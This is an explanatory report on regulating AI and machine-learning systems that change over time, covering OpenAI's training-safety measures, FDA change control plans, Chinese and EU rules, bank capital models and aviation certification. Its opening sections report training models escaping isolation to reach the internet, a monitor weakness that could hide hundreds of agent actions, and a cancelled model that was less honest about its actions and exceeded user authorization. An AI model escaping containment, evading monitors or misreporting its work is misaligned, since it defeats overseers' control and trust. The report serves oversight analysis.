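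OpenAI staff decided for each workload whether it could safely resume. They also expanded monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models above a certain capability. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

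These measures did not prevent another escape. On September 20, a research model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that an agent also reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

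Before resuming training on October 1, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the agents left their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. One new control can halt further model output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

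OpenAI justified the restart by saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That standard allows for routes that are difficult to exploit, and the search could have missed routes that the agents doing it were unable to find. METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, separately reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (October 23, 2026). The outside review provided evidence about the system, but no public account indicates that METR or Redwood could approve or block a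 restart.

OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group of employees and a Safety and Security Committee on the board of its foundation. OpenAI says the advisory group "may" review decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient and that the committee oversees them. This suggests permission to resume came from within the company, though OpenAI has not said who gave it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of observing a fixed delay. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that nothing ensured OpenAI or Anthropic would take that time.

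In late September, OpenAI also canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model that had finished training. In tests it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it more often went beyond what users had authorized. thezvi relays a report in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI hoped to run further reinforcement learning on the same base model. This could remove the faults if they came from the final training, but each new candidate might inherit them if they came from the base model.

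### Safety cases for a training run

On September 28, the day of that news, OpenAI proposed a more regular form of approval in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea of applying safety cases before deployment is older. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covered decisions to develop a system, which included training and fine-tuning.

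The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the documentation would cover. Developers would clean up exploitable tasks and penalize models that cheat. They would measure how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set levels at which they would block further progress. Automated graders would not see the model's reasoning, since rewarding certain reasoning could teach the model to disguise it. Developers would also attack their own isolation systems with versions of the model from the current run, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions.

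Several senior managers would review the argument, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The research managers responsible for a run would be accountable for its safety case and incident response, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

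Approval would work somewhat like a change envelope. A single run changes the weights too many times for managers to review each change, so they would approve the conditions under which the changes occur. Blocking levels and automatic pauses would apply during the run. Unlike Imvaria's agreement with the FDA, this envelope would have no outside approver. The managers judging whether a run was safe might also want it to succeed, although giving the head of safety a veto would reduce that problem.

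A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or to score its answers. If the first model turns out to be misaligned, deleting its weights doesn't remove its influence on the second, so rollback can miss this contamination. In the proposal, OpenAI also says developers should be able to trace these uses and undo their effects. The same problem arises in an agent's skill library when later skills inherit errors from harmful ones.

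OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that they can work yet. He considers a version in which outside auditors can halt development if they find a company's argument for deployment unconvincing. He argues that blocking deployment may come too late and that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He also expects reviewers under commercial pressure to rely on loose judgments and approve dangerous models.

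OpenAI's proposal partly meets the first objection because it applies during training. It is more vulnerable to the second because its reviewers work for the company. Even a weak safety case could be useful if it made the company write down, before a run began, the conditions for stopping it. In September, the company had to decide what would justify a restart while its most valuable training was paused.

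By November 18, OpenAI had said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. Governments had not made such measures compulsory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that risks now emerge during development, but the institute said it was not seeking to mandate requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027.

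Around the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom reports that they did not settle how to enforce this. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. If perplexity were the only trigger, reinforcement learning could make a model much better at planning a cyberattack without the company having to prove again that its safeguards are adequate. The proposal therefore needs the other evaluations that OpenAI would use alongside perplexity.

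### If models learned from ordinary use

The arrangements described so far all assume that the developer does the training. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, considers what would happen if users' activity changed the weights directly. Rules that select models by training compute would become less reliable, because a model could gain abilities after the training counted under those rules. An audit would describe the model only as it was at release. If a pharmaceutical company then used the model for years, its copy might gradually get better at designing dangerous biological agents. There could be at least as many models as users, which Wilf-Townsend suggests might end model-based regulation.

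Liability would also become harder to assign. In his example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, and a software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent then unintentionally teaches the model to discriminate while using it. The agent may not understand how this happened, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls what its model becomes. At present the same laboratories usually have both the expertise and the control, which makes them obvious targets for regulation.

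Entity-based regulation sets rules for a company's practices instead of for particular models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could weaken this approach too, because important changes would happen after the company had finished its work. This is a serious problem if users keep the weights on their own computers. But if the developer hosts every copy, it still decides which signals can change the weights, how far they can move and whether to keep earlier versions. Regulators could make rules about those decisions, and Wilf-Townsend suggests they might regulate how developers allow models to change.

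The events of 2026 give some support to regulating practices. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to their incidents by changing how they vet environments, isolate systems and monitor training, and requiring such practices would still make sense if a model changed every hour. In the insurance case, a rule could require the model's host to repeat the original discrimination tests on changed copies and restore the earlier version if a copy fails. Courts could then ask whether the host had run the tests, which is a clearer question than who taught the model to discriminate.

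Wilf-Townsend also expects pressure for continuous monitoring, and warns that monitoring individual users' models would threaten privacy. Such monitoring would also miss some harms. OpenAI's monitors look for suspicious actions, such as data theft, but a single refusal to insure someone rarely proves discrimination. If one insurance agent's copy of a model rejected 10 of 100 white applicants and 15 of 100 Black applicants, the gap could easily be chance. Combining data from many agents would give a larger sample, but if each copy had learned something different, the average could hide the few that discriminate.

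The host could instead give every copy the same 1,000 pairs of invented applications, with the two in each pair identical except for the applicant's race. This would test each copy separately without requiring access to anyone's conversations. Each weekly test of a million copies would take 2 billion responses. Cursor Tab was already handling about 2.8 billion requests a week in September 2025, so the volume is technically possible, but the host would be paying for it to check only one kind of harm.

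## Advance authorization of changes in medicine, EU law and banking

Under OpenAI's proposal for safety cases, the company's own managers would approve the conditions under which a model may change. For medical devices, an outside regulator can approve such conditions before the device goes on sale. In the United States, the maker writes them into a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the maker can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

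### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely impact. The December 2024 edition recommends the same three parts and illustrates them with hypothetical devices. One is an intensive care monitor that analyzes heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies.

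The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. For the monitor, the planned change is retraining on more data until false alarms fall significantly, while keeping sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, within a fixed margin of the original. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The description also covers how often updates will happen, whether software will apply them automatically, and whether every device will receive the same ones.

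The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release it. The test data must stay separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The protocol states what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or observed drift, and sets the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. For the release, it covers what the maker will tell users, how the labeling will change and how the maker will monitor the new version. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for a rollback.

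A version that misses its pass marks should stay out of use, and the maker should record the failure. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the final guidance clarified an exception, which lets the maker test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. That makes sense when somebody has loaded the wrong test file, but each retest gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

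The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, then of all the changes together. Suppose the monitor's maker also plans to support a new brand of sensor. Retraining the model and adding the sensor might each work well alone, but the retrained model might misread the new sensors. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update also combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

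The FDA recommends comparing every new version with both the original device and the latest version. Comparison with the original prevents small losses from accumulating without limit, as they could under OmniPilot's gate, though successive versions can still decline toward the edge of the margin.

Once the FDA has authorized a plan, the maker runs the tests and keeps the results in its own records. The FDA does not intend to review those changes again, even when the maker later submits something else. The FDA therefore sets the criteria, but the maker decides whether a new version meets them. If the maker ignores the plan, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded under federal law, and the FDA could seek to seize it or obtain an injunction.

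### Which changes fit

A plan can cover retraining to improve performance, new sources of input, and some changes in use, such as tuning a device for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The device must keep the same intended use and, in most cases, the same medical conditions and patients the FDA authorized it for. The December 2024 edition illustrates these limits with hypothetical examples.

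| Device | Fits its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining that reduces false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on more phones whose cameras meet set specifications | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving the software to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the planned one |
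| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and support for more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

Advance permission depends on the method as well as the change itself. The maker of the ventilator software planned the retraining but could not follow the protocol, so the permission no longer applied. The monitor's maker retrained its model and noticed that the model could now predict instability before it started. This could help patients, but nobody had planned how to test such predictions, so the maker cannot advertise the ability without a new submission.

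Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the August 2025 edition also explains when a change still requires a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding. Changes too minor to have needed a submission do not belong in a plan, and the maker only has to document them.

### Automatic and site-specific changes

The December 2024 edition applies both to changes that involve a person and to changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes but regards them as more complex. It suggests that makers set boundaries on what automatic updates may do and discuss them with the agency before submitting a plan.

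In practice, makers generally lock AI devices once they are authorized, according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, so any devices that keep learning in use are exceptions. Afdideh and colleagues also report that the FDA cleared or authorized more than 1,500 AI devices from 1995 to June 2026. That total includes devices without change plans, so the number with plans must be smaller.

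A plan may also allow different changes at different hospitals. The ventilator software, for instance, could adapt to the patients at each site. The maker has to explain which local conditions justify a local version, and the labeling should describe the version each site is using. But a local version needs local evidence, which may be scarce. With 40 suitable patients, a hospital could estimate a sensitivity of about 90% only to within roughly nine percentage points, so an apparent improvement there could easily be due to chance.

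### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve is an example of a device updated under a plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for its maker, Imvaria, compared its first two versions in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (July 2026). They say the update followed a plan in the device's original authorization in 2024, before the clearance of November 2025.

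The first version of Fibresolve analyzes only a chest CT scan and predicts whether the patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) or another of the more than 200 diseases that can look like it. The authorized change added a second model, which uses the scan and the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air the patient can breathe out after a full breath. Fibresolve combines the outputs of the two models. If the forced vital capacity is missing, it uses the first version instead.

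Imvaria trained the new model on the same group of patients as the old one, so the update used no data from Fibresolve's use in hospitals. The additional measurements were included in 63% of these training cases, and none of the patients were in the test set. The update changed the model's design and inputs, so it differs from the continual learning that change plans could in principle allow.

The new version had to meet the endpoints set for the original device, which were a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without IPF whom Fibresolve correctly identifies as not having it. The new version also had to be non-inferior to the old one. If $\Delta$ is the new version's sensitivity or specificity minus the old version's, it passes when

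$$\text{lower confidence limit of }\Delta>-10\text{ percentage points}.$$

This rule puts the burden of proof on the maker. A small test gives a wide confidence interval, which may extend below −10 points even if the new version is as good as the old one.

Both versions analyzed scans from the 300 patients in the study that supported the first authorization. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

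| Patients | Version 1 correct | Version 2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| All scans, with IPF (83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| All scans, without IPF (217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |
| Thin-slice diagnostic scans, with IPF (40) | 22 (55.0%) | 23 (57.5%) |
| Thin-slice diagnostic scans, without IPF (97) | 80 (82.5%) | 82 (84.5%) |

Across all scans, the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity was −1.2 to +9.1 points, and for the change in specificity it was −0.5 to +3.7 points. Both lower limits are well above −10 points, so the new version passed.

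There is much less evidence that the new version is better. It was right about six more patients than the old one, and the two disagreed about ten, so it must have corrected eight of the old version's errors and made two new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the improvements as modest. They also report a p-value of 1.00 for a comparison of the versions, but the test seems to compare only how often each one diagnosed IPF. Both did so 63 times, and the test would have given the same result if one version had picked the wrong 63 patients.

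The pass marks were lenient. One required a sensitivity above 30%, which a device can achieve while missing more than two-thirds of IPF patients. The 10-point margin is also large for a device that starts at 41%, although it would take a far larger test to prove that a version truly nine points worse was within the margin. Fibresolve is an aid to diagnosis before invasive tests, so doctors don't have to rely on it alone. Still, both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF cases among patients with well-preserved lung function, whose disease is hardest to see.

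Using the same patients for both versions made the comparison more precise, because differences between patients could not affect it. But registries and trials collected these cases between 2005 and 2018, so the test could not reveal a problem with newer scanners or with changes in who gets scanned. If Imvaria tested many later versions on the same 300 patients, it might also choose versions that suited those patients by chance.

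### China's locked algorithms

China's medical device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, does not allow a device to learn while in use. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, explain that makers must lock the algorithm but can release new versions. Major changes need the regulator's review, while makers manage minor ones through their own quality systems.

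In China, a change to the algorithm itself normally counts as major. Fibresolve's second version would presumably have needed a new review there, because it added a new model. If the maker only adds training data, the change is major if performance differs by a statistically significant amount from that of the last registered version.

Improvements count too, so a retrained model that does clearly better must go through review. The classification also depends on the size of the test. Suppose retraining raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 92%. If the maker tests each version on 200 patients, the difference will usually not be significant, and the change will count as minor. With 5,000 patients each, the difference usually will be significant, and the same change will count as major.

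A small test therefore helps a maker avoid review, even if the new version is worse. The regulator could remove this advantage by setting a minimum test size, or by requiring makers to show that any difference is smaller than a stated margin. Under a non-inferiority rule like Fibresolve's, a small test makes release harder. One strength of the Chinese rule is that it compares the new version with the last registered one, so a large enough test can catch a series of small declines.

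### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software for uses such as hiring. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets these requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release, or to its performance, is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change during the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in that assessment, so planned retraining by engineers should not count as one either.

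This is the same basic idea as an FDA change plan, but the Act specifies less about what the plan must contain. In *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021) criticized the first draft for implying a need for change protocols without setting out their requirements. Afdideh and colleagues write that it is still unclear what counts as a substantial change, and that no EU law has yet created an equivalent of the FDA's plans. A device maker must also satisfy the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which the AI Act does not replace.

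For many high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, including hiring software, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Under the exception, a provider could decide which future changes to allow, assess them and later apply them. Authorities can inspect the documentation, but nobody outside the company has to approve the plan before the system starts learning.

Article 15 of the Act has a separate rule for feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. If a system keeps learning, its provider must design it to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

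A model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could create such a feedback loop. Suppose 100 patients show a certain pattern of symptoms, and 40 of them would develop sepsis without treatment. The model warns the doctors, who treat the patients early and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The hospital's records then show sepsis in 10 of the 100 patients. A model retrained on these records without information about treatment would estimate the risk at 10% instead of 40%, and might stop giving the warnings that prompted early treatment. To comply, a provider might include treatments in the training data or estimate what would have happened without them. The Act lets the provider choose the method and sets no numerical limit on any remaining effect of the loop.

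These provisions do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and delayed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

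### Bank capital models

EU banking law controls model changes for a different reason. A bank must hold capital to absorb losses on its loans, and supervisors let some banks calculate the amount with their own models. A model that rates the loans as safer lets the bank hold less capital, so the bank has an incentive to favor changes that lower its estimates of risk.

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank to get its supervisor's permission before it materially changes a model it uses to calculate its capital requirements. For less important changes, the bank only has to notify the supervisor. Some kinds of change always count as material, while others count because of their effect on the bank's risk-weighted exposures, which are its loans adjusted for risk. For credit-risk models, Delegated Regulation 529/2014, as adopted in 2014, sets the threshold at a 15% fall in risk-weighted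 exposures for the loans the model covers, or a 1.5% fall for the bank's credit risk as a whole.

Suppose a new mortgage model lowers a bank's risk-weighted exposures from €40 billion to €33 billion. The bank needs permission for this 17.5% fall, which would release €560 million of capital at the basic minimum capital requirement of 8%. It needs permission even if the new model is more accurate, because the threshold is based on what the bank stands to gain, so an equally large rise in exposures would not cross it.

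The regulation also forbids banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones. The EU guidelines on modified general-purpose models left open a similar question about repeated fine-tuning. The ban on splitting would not catch separate small changes that all happened to lower the capital requirement, unless the supervisor also compared the current model with the one it last approved.

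The supervisor authorizes material changes one release at a time. It judges a finished proposal instead of approving a class of future ones, so the bank does not have to foresee the change but must wait for a decision.

### Turning a plan into automatic decisions

A change plan can specify tests without specifying the software to run them. Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS to provide that software. Each time new data arrive, AEGIS adds them to the training set, retrains the model, and evaluates the new version on a fixed set of test patients. It then applies its rules in order of priority and chooses one of four decisions: approve, approve with conditions, send to clinical review, or reject. A separate alarm indicates that the version already in use may be failing.

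AEGIS was tested on a model that predicts sepsis from hospital records. It rejects a candidate model with a sensitivity below 0.65. It requires a clinical review if sensitivity is below 0.66, if specificity is below 0.60, or if performance falls more than 0.015 below a fixed reference. For sensitivity, that reference was the first model's score of 0.723. AEGIS also gives each batch of data a drift score from 0 to 1 by comparing the distributions of 34 measurements with earlier data. A score between 0.30 and 0.70 leads to conditional approval, and one above 0.90 can contribute to an alarm.

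| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Patients from the same hospital | 0.723–0.753 | 0.926–0.933 | 0 | Approve |
| 6 | Patients from another hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.412 | Approve with conditions |
| 7 | Clean batch, but other-hospital data in the training set | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme distortions | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
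| 9 | Clean data | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.029 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

Afdideh and colleagues designed rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions. They acknowledge that the results therefore show mainly that the software can reach all four decisions and raise an alarm.

Some of the approvals also look questionable. The round 7 model went to review because its sensitivity was 0.021 below the reference. The round 8 model was 0.026 below and should have gone to review under the same rule, but AEGIS approved it. Afdideh and colleagues argue that an alarm about the old model makes it more urgent to release the new one. That would be a good reason if the new model handled the distorted records better, but good results on the fixed test patients do not show that it does. In round 9, AEGIS approved a model that gave false alarms for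 14.4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 6.7% for the first model. Nurses who have to respond to twice as many false alarms might not consider this an improvement. The researchers describe all their thresholds as illustrative and say that real ones would need a proper hazard analysis.

Another test of the drift score used real differences between two hospitals. With batches of 25 patients, the score was higher for a batch from the other hospital than for one from the same hospital 82% of the time. With batches of 100 or more, it was higher every time. At the 0.30 threshold, it detected every batch of 500 patients from the other hospital and raised no false alarms on same-hospital batches. This is good evidence that AEGIS can detect changes in a hospital's patients or measurements, given enough data.

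The score cannot detect a change in how the measurements relate to the disease, such as a new definition of sepsis. The fixed test set would not detect it either, because its labels would follow the old definition, like the outdated answers in Akhtyamov's simulation.

AEGIS was run on a second task, outlining brain tumors in scans, with real differences between collections of images. The same software worked for both tasks, but each needed its own measures and thresholds. People still have to choose these, and choosing them well is most of the work of writing a change plan.

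### Changes that nobody planned

One objection to advance authorization is that a plan can cover only what its writers foresee, while learning systems are useful partly because they can adapt to what nobody foresaw. Regulators answer that anything outside the plan goes through the ordinary process. In the United States, the maker can submit the changed device or ask to revise the plan, and the FDA says it will focus on whatever has changed most. Gilbert and colleagues, writing about the FDA's earlier proposal, considered this approach rational and proportionate. They saw it as only a small departure from the old system, because the regulator still sets the boundary before the device goes on sale.

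Requiring a regulator to review a new version before it is used protects patients from untested changes, but the old version stays in use during the review. If a new disease makes the old version unreliable, the delay can harm patients.

Good drafting can reduce the problem. The plan for the skin-lesion software sets minimum camera specifications instead of listing phones, so it covers phones that did not exist when the maker wrote it. The FDA also says that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. But a plan that allowed any change that passed its tests would depend entirely on those tests, which might miss damage from an unusual change. The FDA therefore has good reason to prefer a few specific changes, even though this leaves less room for adaptation.

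Planned changes can also have unforeseen effects, and regulators have a weaker answer to these. Retraining may fit the plan and pass every test, yet harm a group of patients whom the tests did not measure separately. Finding such harm depends on monitoring after release. Gilbert and colleagues approved of the FDA's approach on the condition that the regulator is sufficiently involved in overseeing that monitoring.

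That condition does not seem to have been met. The FDA expects makers to monitor their devices, but its database records individual adverse events. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 such reports, covering 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. The review concluded that the system was insufficient for assessing whether the devices were safe and effective. A gradual loss of accuracy is not an adverse event, so it does not have to be reported. If a device's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% over two years, it would miss twice as many cases, but each miss could look like an ordinary error.

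## Frozen models and run-time limits in aviation and road vehicles

The FDA can approve a plan for a medical device's future changes, but aviation regulators have so far been less willing to let a machine learning system change in service. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on its proposed rules, which would not permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers would train each new version offline and introduce it through a controlled, documented process.

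Since the 1960s, engineers have also flown controllers that adjust themselves in the air. A certified backup can limit what such a controller does, so nobody has to certify what it learns.

### What an aircraft certificate establishes

To certify an aircraft system, its maker first works out what would happen if each function failed. The worst outcome determines how much evidence the maker must produce. Engineers then break the aircraft's functions down into requirements for systems, and those into requirements for software and hardware. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lists the main standards for this work, including ARP4754 for systems and DO-178 for software.

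A reviewer should be able to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, and each requirement forward to a test. A line of code that sounds a warning when the landing gear is up below 500 feet has an obvious purpose, but a neural network weight of 0.137 does not. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, identifies this as a gap in existing certification, because engineers cannot directly trace the design that training produces to the aircraft's requirements.

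The evidence also depends on stated operating conditions. Rushby explains in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that engineers verify a conventional flight controller against a mathematical model of the aircraft. They then show that it tolerates differences between the model and the real aircraft, such as dents, paint and weight distribution. The software must implement the design exactly, and flight tests check the result.

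All this evidence describes one configuration. If engineers change the landing-gear warning, they can trace the change to one requirement and repeat the tests that depend on it. Retraining a neural network can change every weight, and each weight can affect many outputs, so engineers have no comparable way to tell which test results still hold.

### Learning assurance

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems should meet the same certification standards as any other aircraft system. But a rule that demanded a separate requirement for every weight would exclude neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that machine learning can help with problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as perception in poor visibility.

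EASA's answer is learning assurance. Werner and colleagues define this as all the actions needed to ensure, with sufficient confidence, that developers find and correct errors in the learning process so that the machine learning component performs as required. Much of the evidence therefore concerns the data and training.

The developer begins with a concept of operations, which describes the users, their tasks and what the system will do for them. The developer then defines the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system should work. Next, the developer carries out a functional analysis, dividing the system's job into smaller functions and identifying those that will use machine learning. The developer defines an operational design domain for these functions, which describes the model's own operating conditions in more detail and guides data collection.

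Suppose the system finds the runway in camera images to help a pilot land. Its operational domain might be daytime approaches with at least 5 kilometers of visibility. The model's operational design domain would also include the angle of the sun, dirt on the lens and the size of the runway in pixels, and would cover both the range of these conditions and how often they occur. If the sun is low in 20% of real approaches but in only 1% of the training images, the training images include low sun but underrepresent it.

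The developer then prepares the data, trains the model and verifies it. Converting the model to run on aircraft hardware can change its outputs, for example by rounding its weights, so the developer verifies the converted version too. EASA calls this the W-shaped process. It extends the conventional V-shaped development process, which pairs each design step with a check.

If the developer retrained the landing aid on more images with a low sun and changed nothing else, only part of the evidence would still apply.

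| Evidence | What it establishes | After the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Who uses the system, and for what | Still valid |
| Operational domain and functional analysis | Where the system works and what each part does | Still valid |
| Operational design domain | Which conditions the model must handle | Still valid if it already covered a low sun |
| Data management | The images are correct and representative, and the test set is independent | Needs repeating for the new images |
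| Training record | How the developer produced the weights | Needs replacing, though the architecture is the same |
| Verification of the trained model | Accuracy and robustness | No longer valid |
| Verification on aircraft hardware | The installed model gives the right outputs in time | Invalid for the outputs, probably still valid for timing |
| Safety assessment | The aircraft is safe given the model's error rate | Needs checking against the new error rate |

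Even a tiny weight change invalidates the accuracy results, unless someone can prove a limit on its effect.

This evidence is harder to replace for some systems than for others. Werner and colleagues applied their methods to a collision-avoidance system based on ACAS X, which looks up its advice to pilots in precalculated tables. The tables are too large to store easily on certified hardware. A neural network can compress them but makes errors, so researchers have proposed hybrid designs that keep the data correct. Suppose a hybrid stores a correction for every table entry that the network gets wrong. Retraining the network would make the corrections useless, but software could generate new ones by comparing the new network's output with every entry in the table. The landing aid has no complete table of correct answers, so after retraining, its developer would have to decide again whether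 the test images were good enough.

EASA specifies what developers should show but lets them choose most of the methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework* supplies some of these methods. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only some of EASA's objectives, so following it would not produce a complete assurance case.

### The rules on learning in flight

EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. EASA says the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

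In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act. EASA told Halldale that the framework deliberately prevents adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems and initially limits how critical those systems may be. The AI Act does not require this ban, since its rule on feedback loops covers high-risk systems that keep learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, and EASA intends it to connect the specifications to existing aviation rules.

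EASA (2026) has proposed a third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until August 12, that adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. A developer can use reinforcement learning to train a controller in a simulator, freeze the weights and then apply for approval, so its inclusion does not mean that systems may learn in flight.

The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE is equally restrictive. It covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and requires all training to take place offline. It also excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, which need the two highest levels of assurance. The presentation treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, with no category for a model that is still improving.

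The two organizations had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. Their first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use until its maker releases a new version, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. A maker can finish assessing learned AI before release and repeat the assessment for each version, but assurance of learning AI would have to continue for as long as the system was in use. The roadmap sets a direction for the agency's work and is not a regulation.

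The distinction between learned and learning AI depends on whether the system learns during operation, not on how often it changes. Engineers can retrain a model every night and install it in frozen form each morning, and it is still learned AI. A controller that adjusts a single number during flight is learning AI, although few people would call it artificial intelligence.

The US also lacks a settled method for certifying frozen models. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 research project, describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

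### Adaptive flight control and the X-15

A flight controller compares what an aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference, called the error. Suppose it issues a command equal to a gain $K$ times the error $e$, and each unit of command reduces the error by $b$. After one step the error is

$$e'=(1-bK)\,e.$$

With $b=1$ and $K=0.5$, the error halves at each step. But control surfaces have more effect at higher speeds. If the aircraft accelerates until $b=5$, the multiplier becomes $-1.5$, so every correction overshoots and the error grows by half at each step. If $K$ is then lowered to 0.1, the error again halves at each step.

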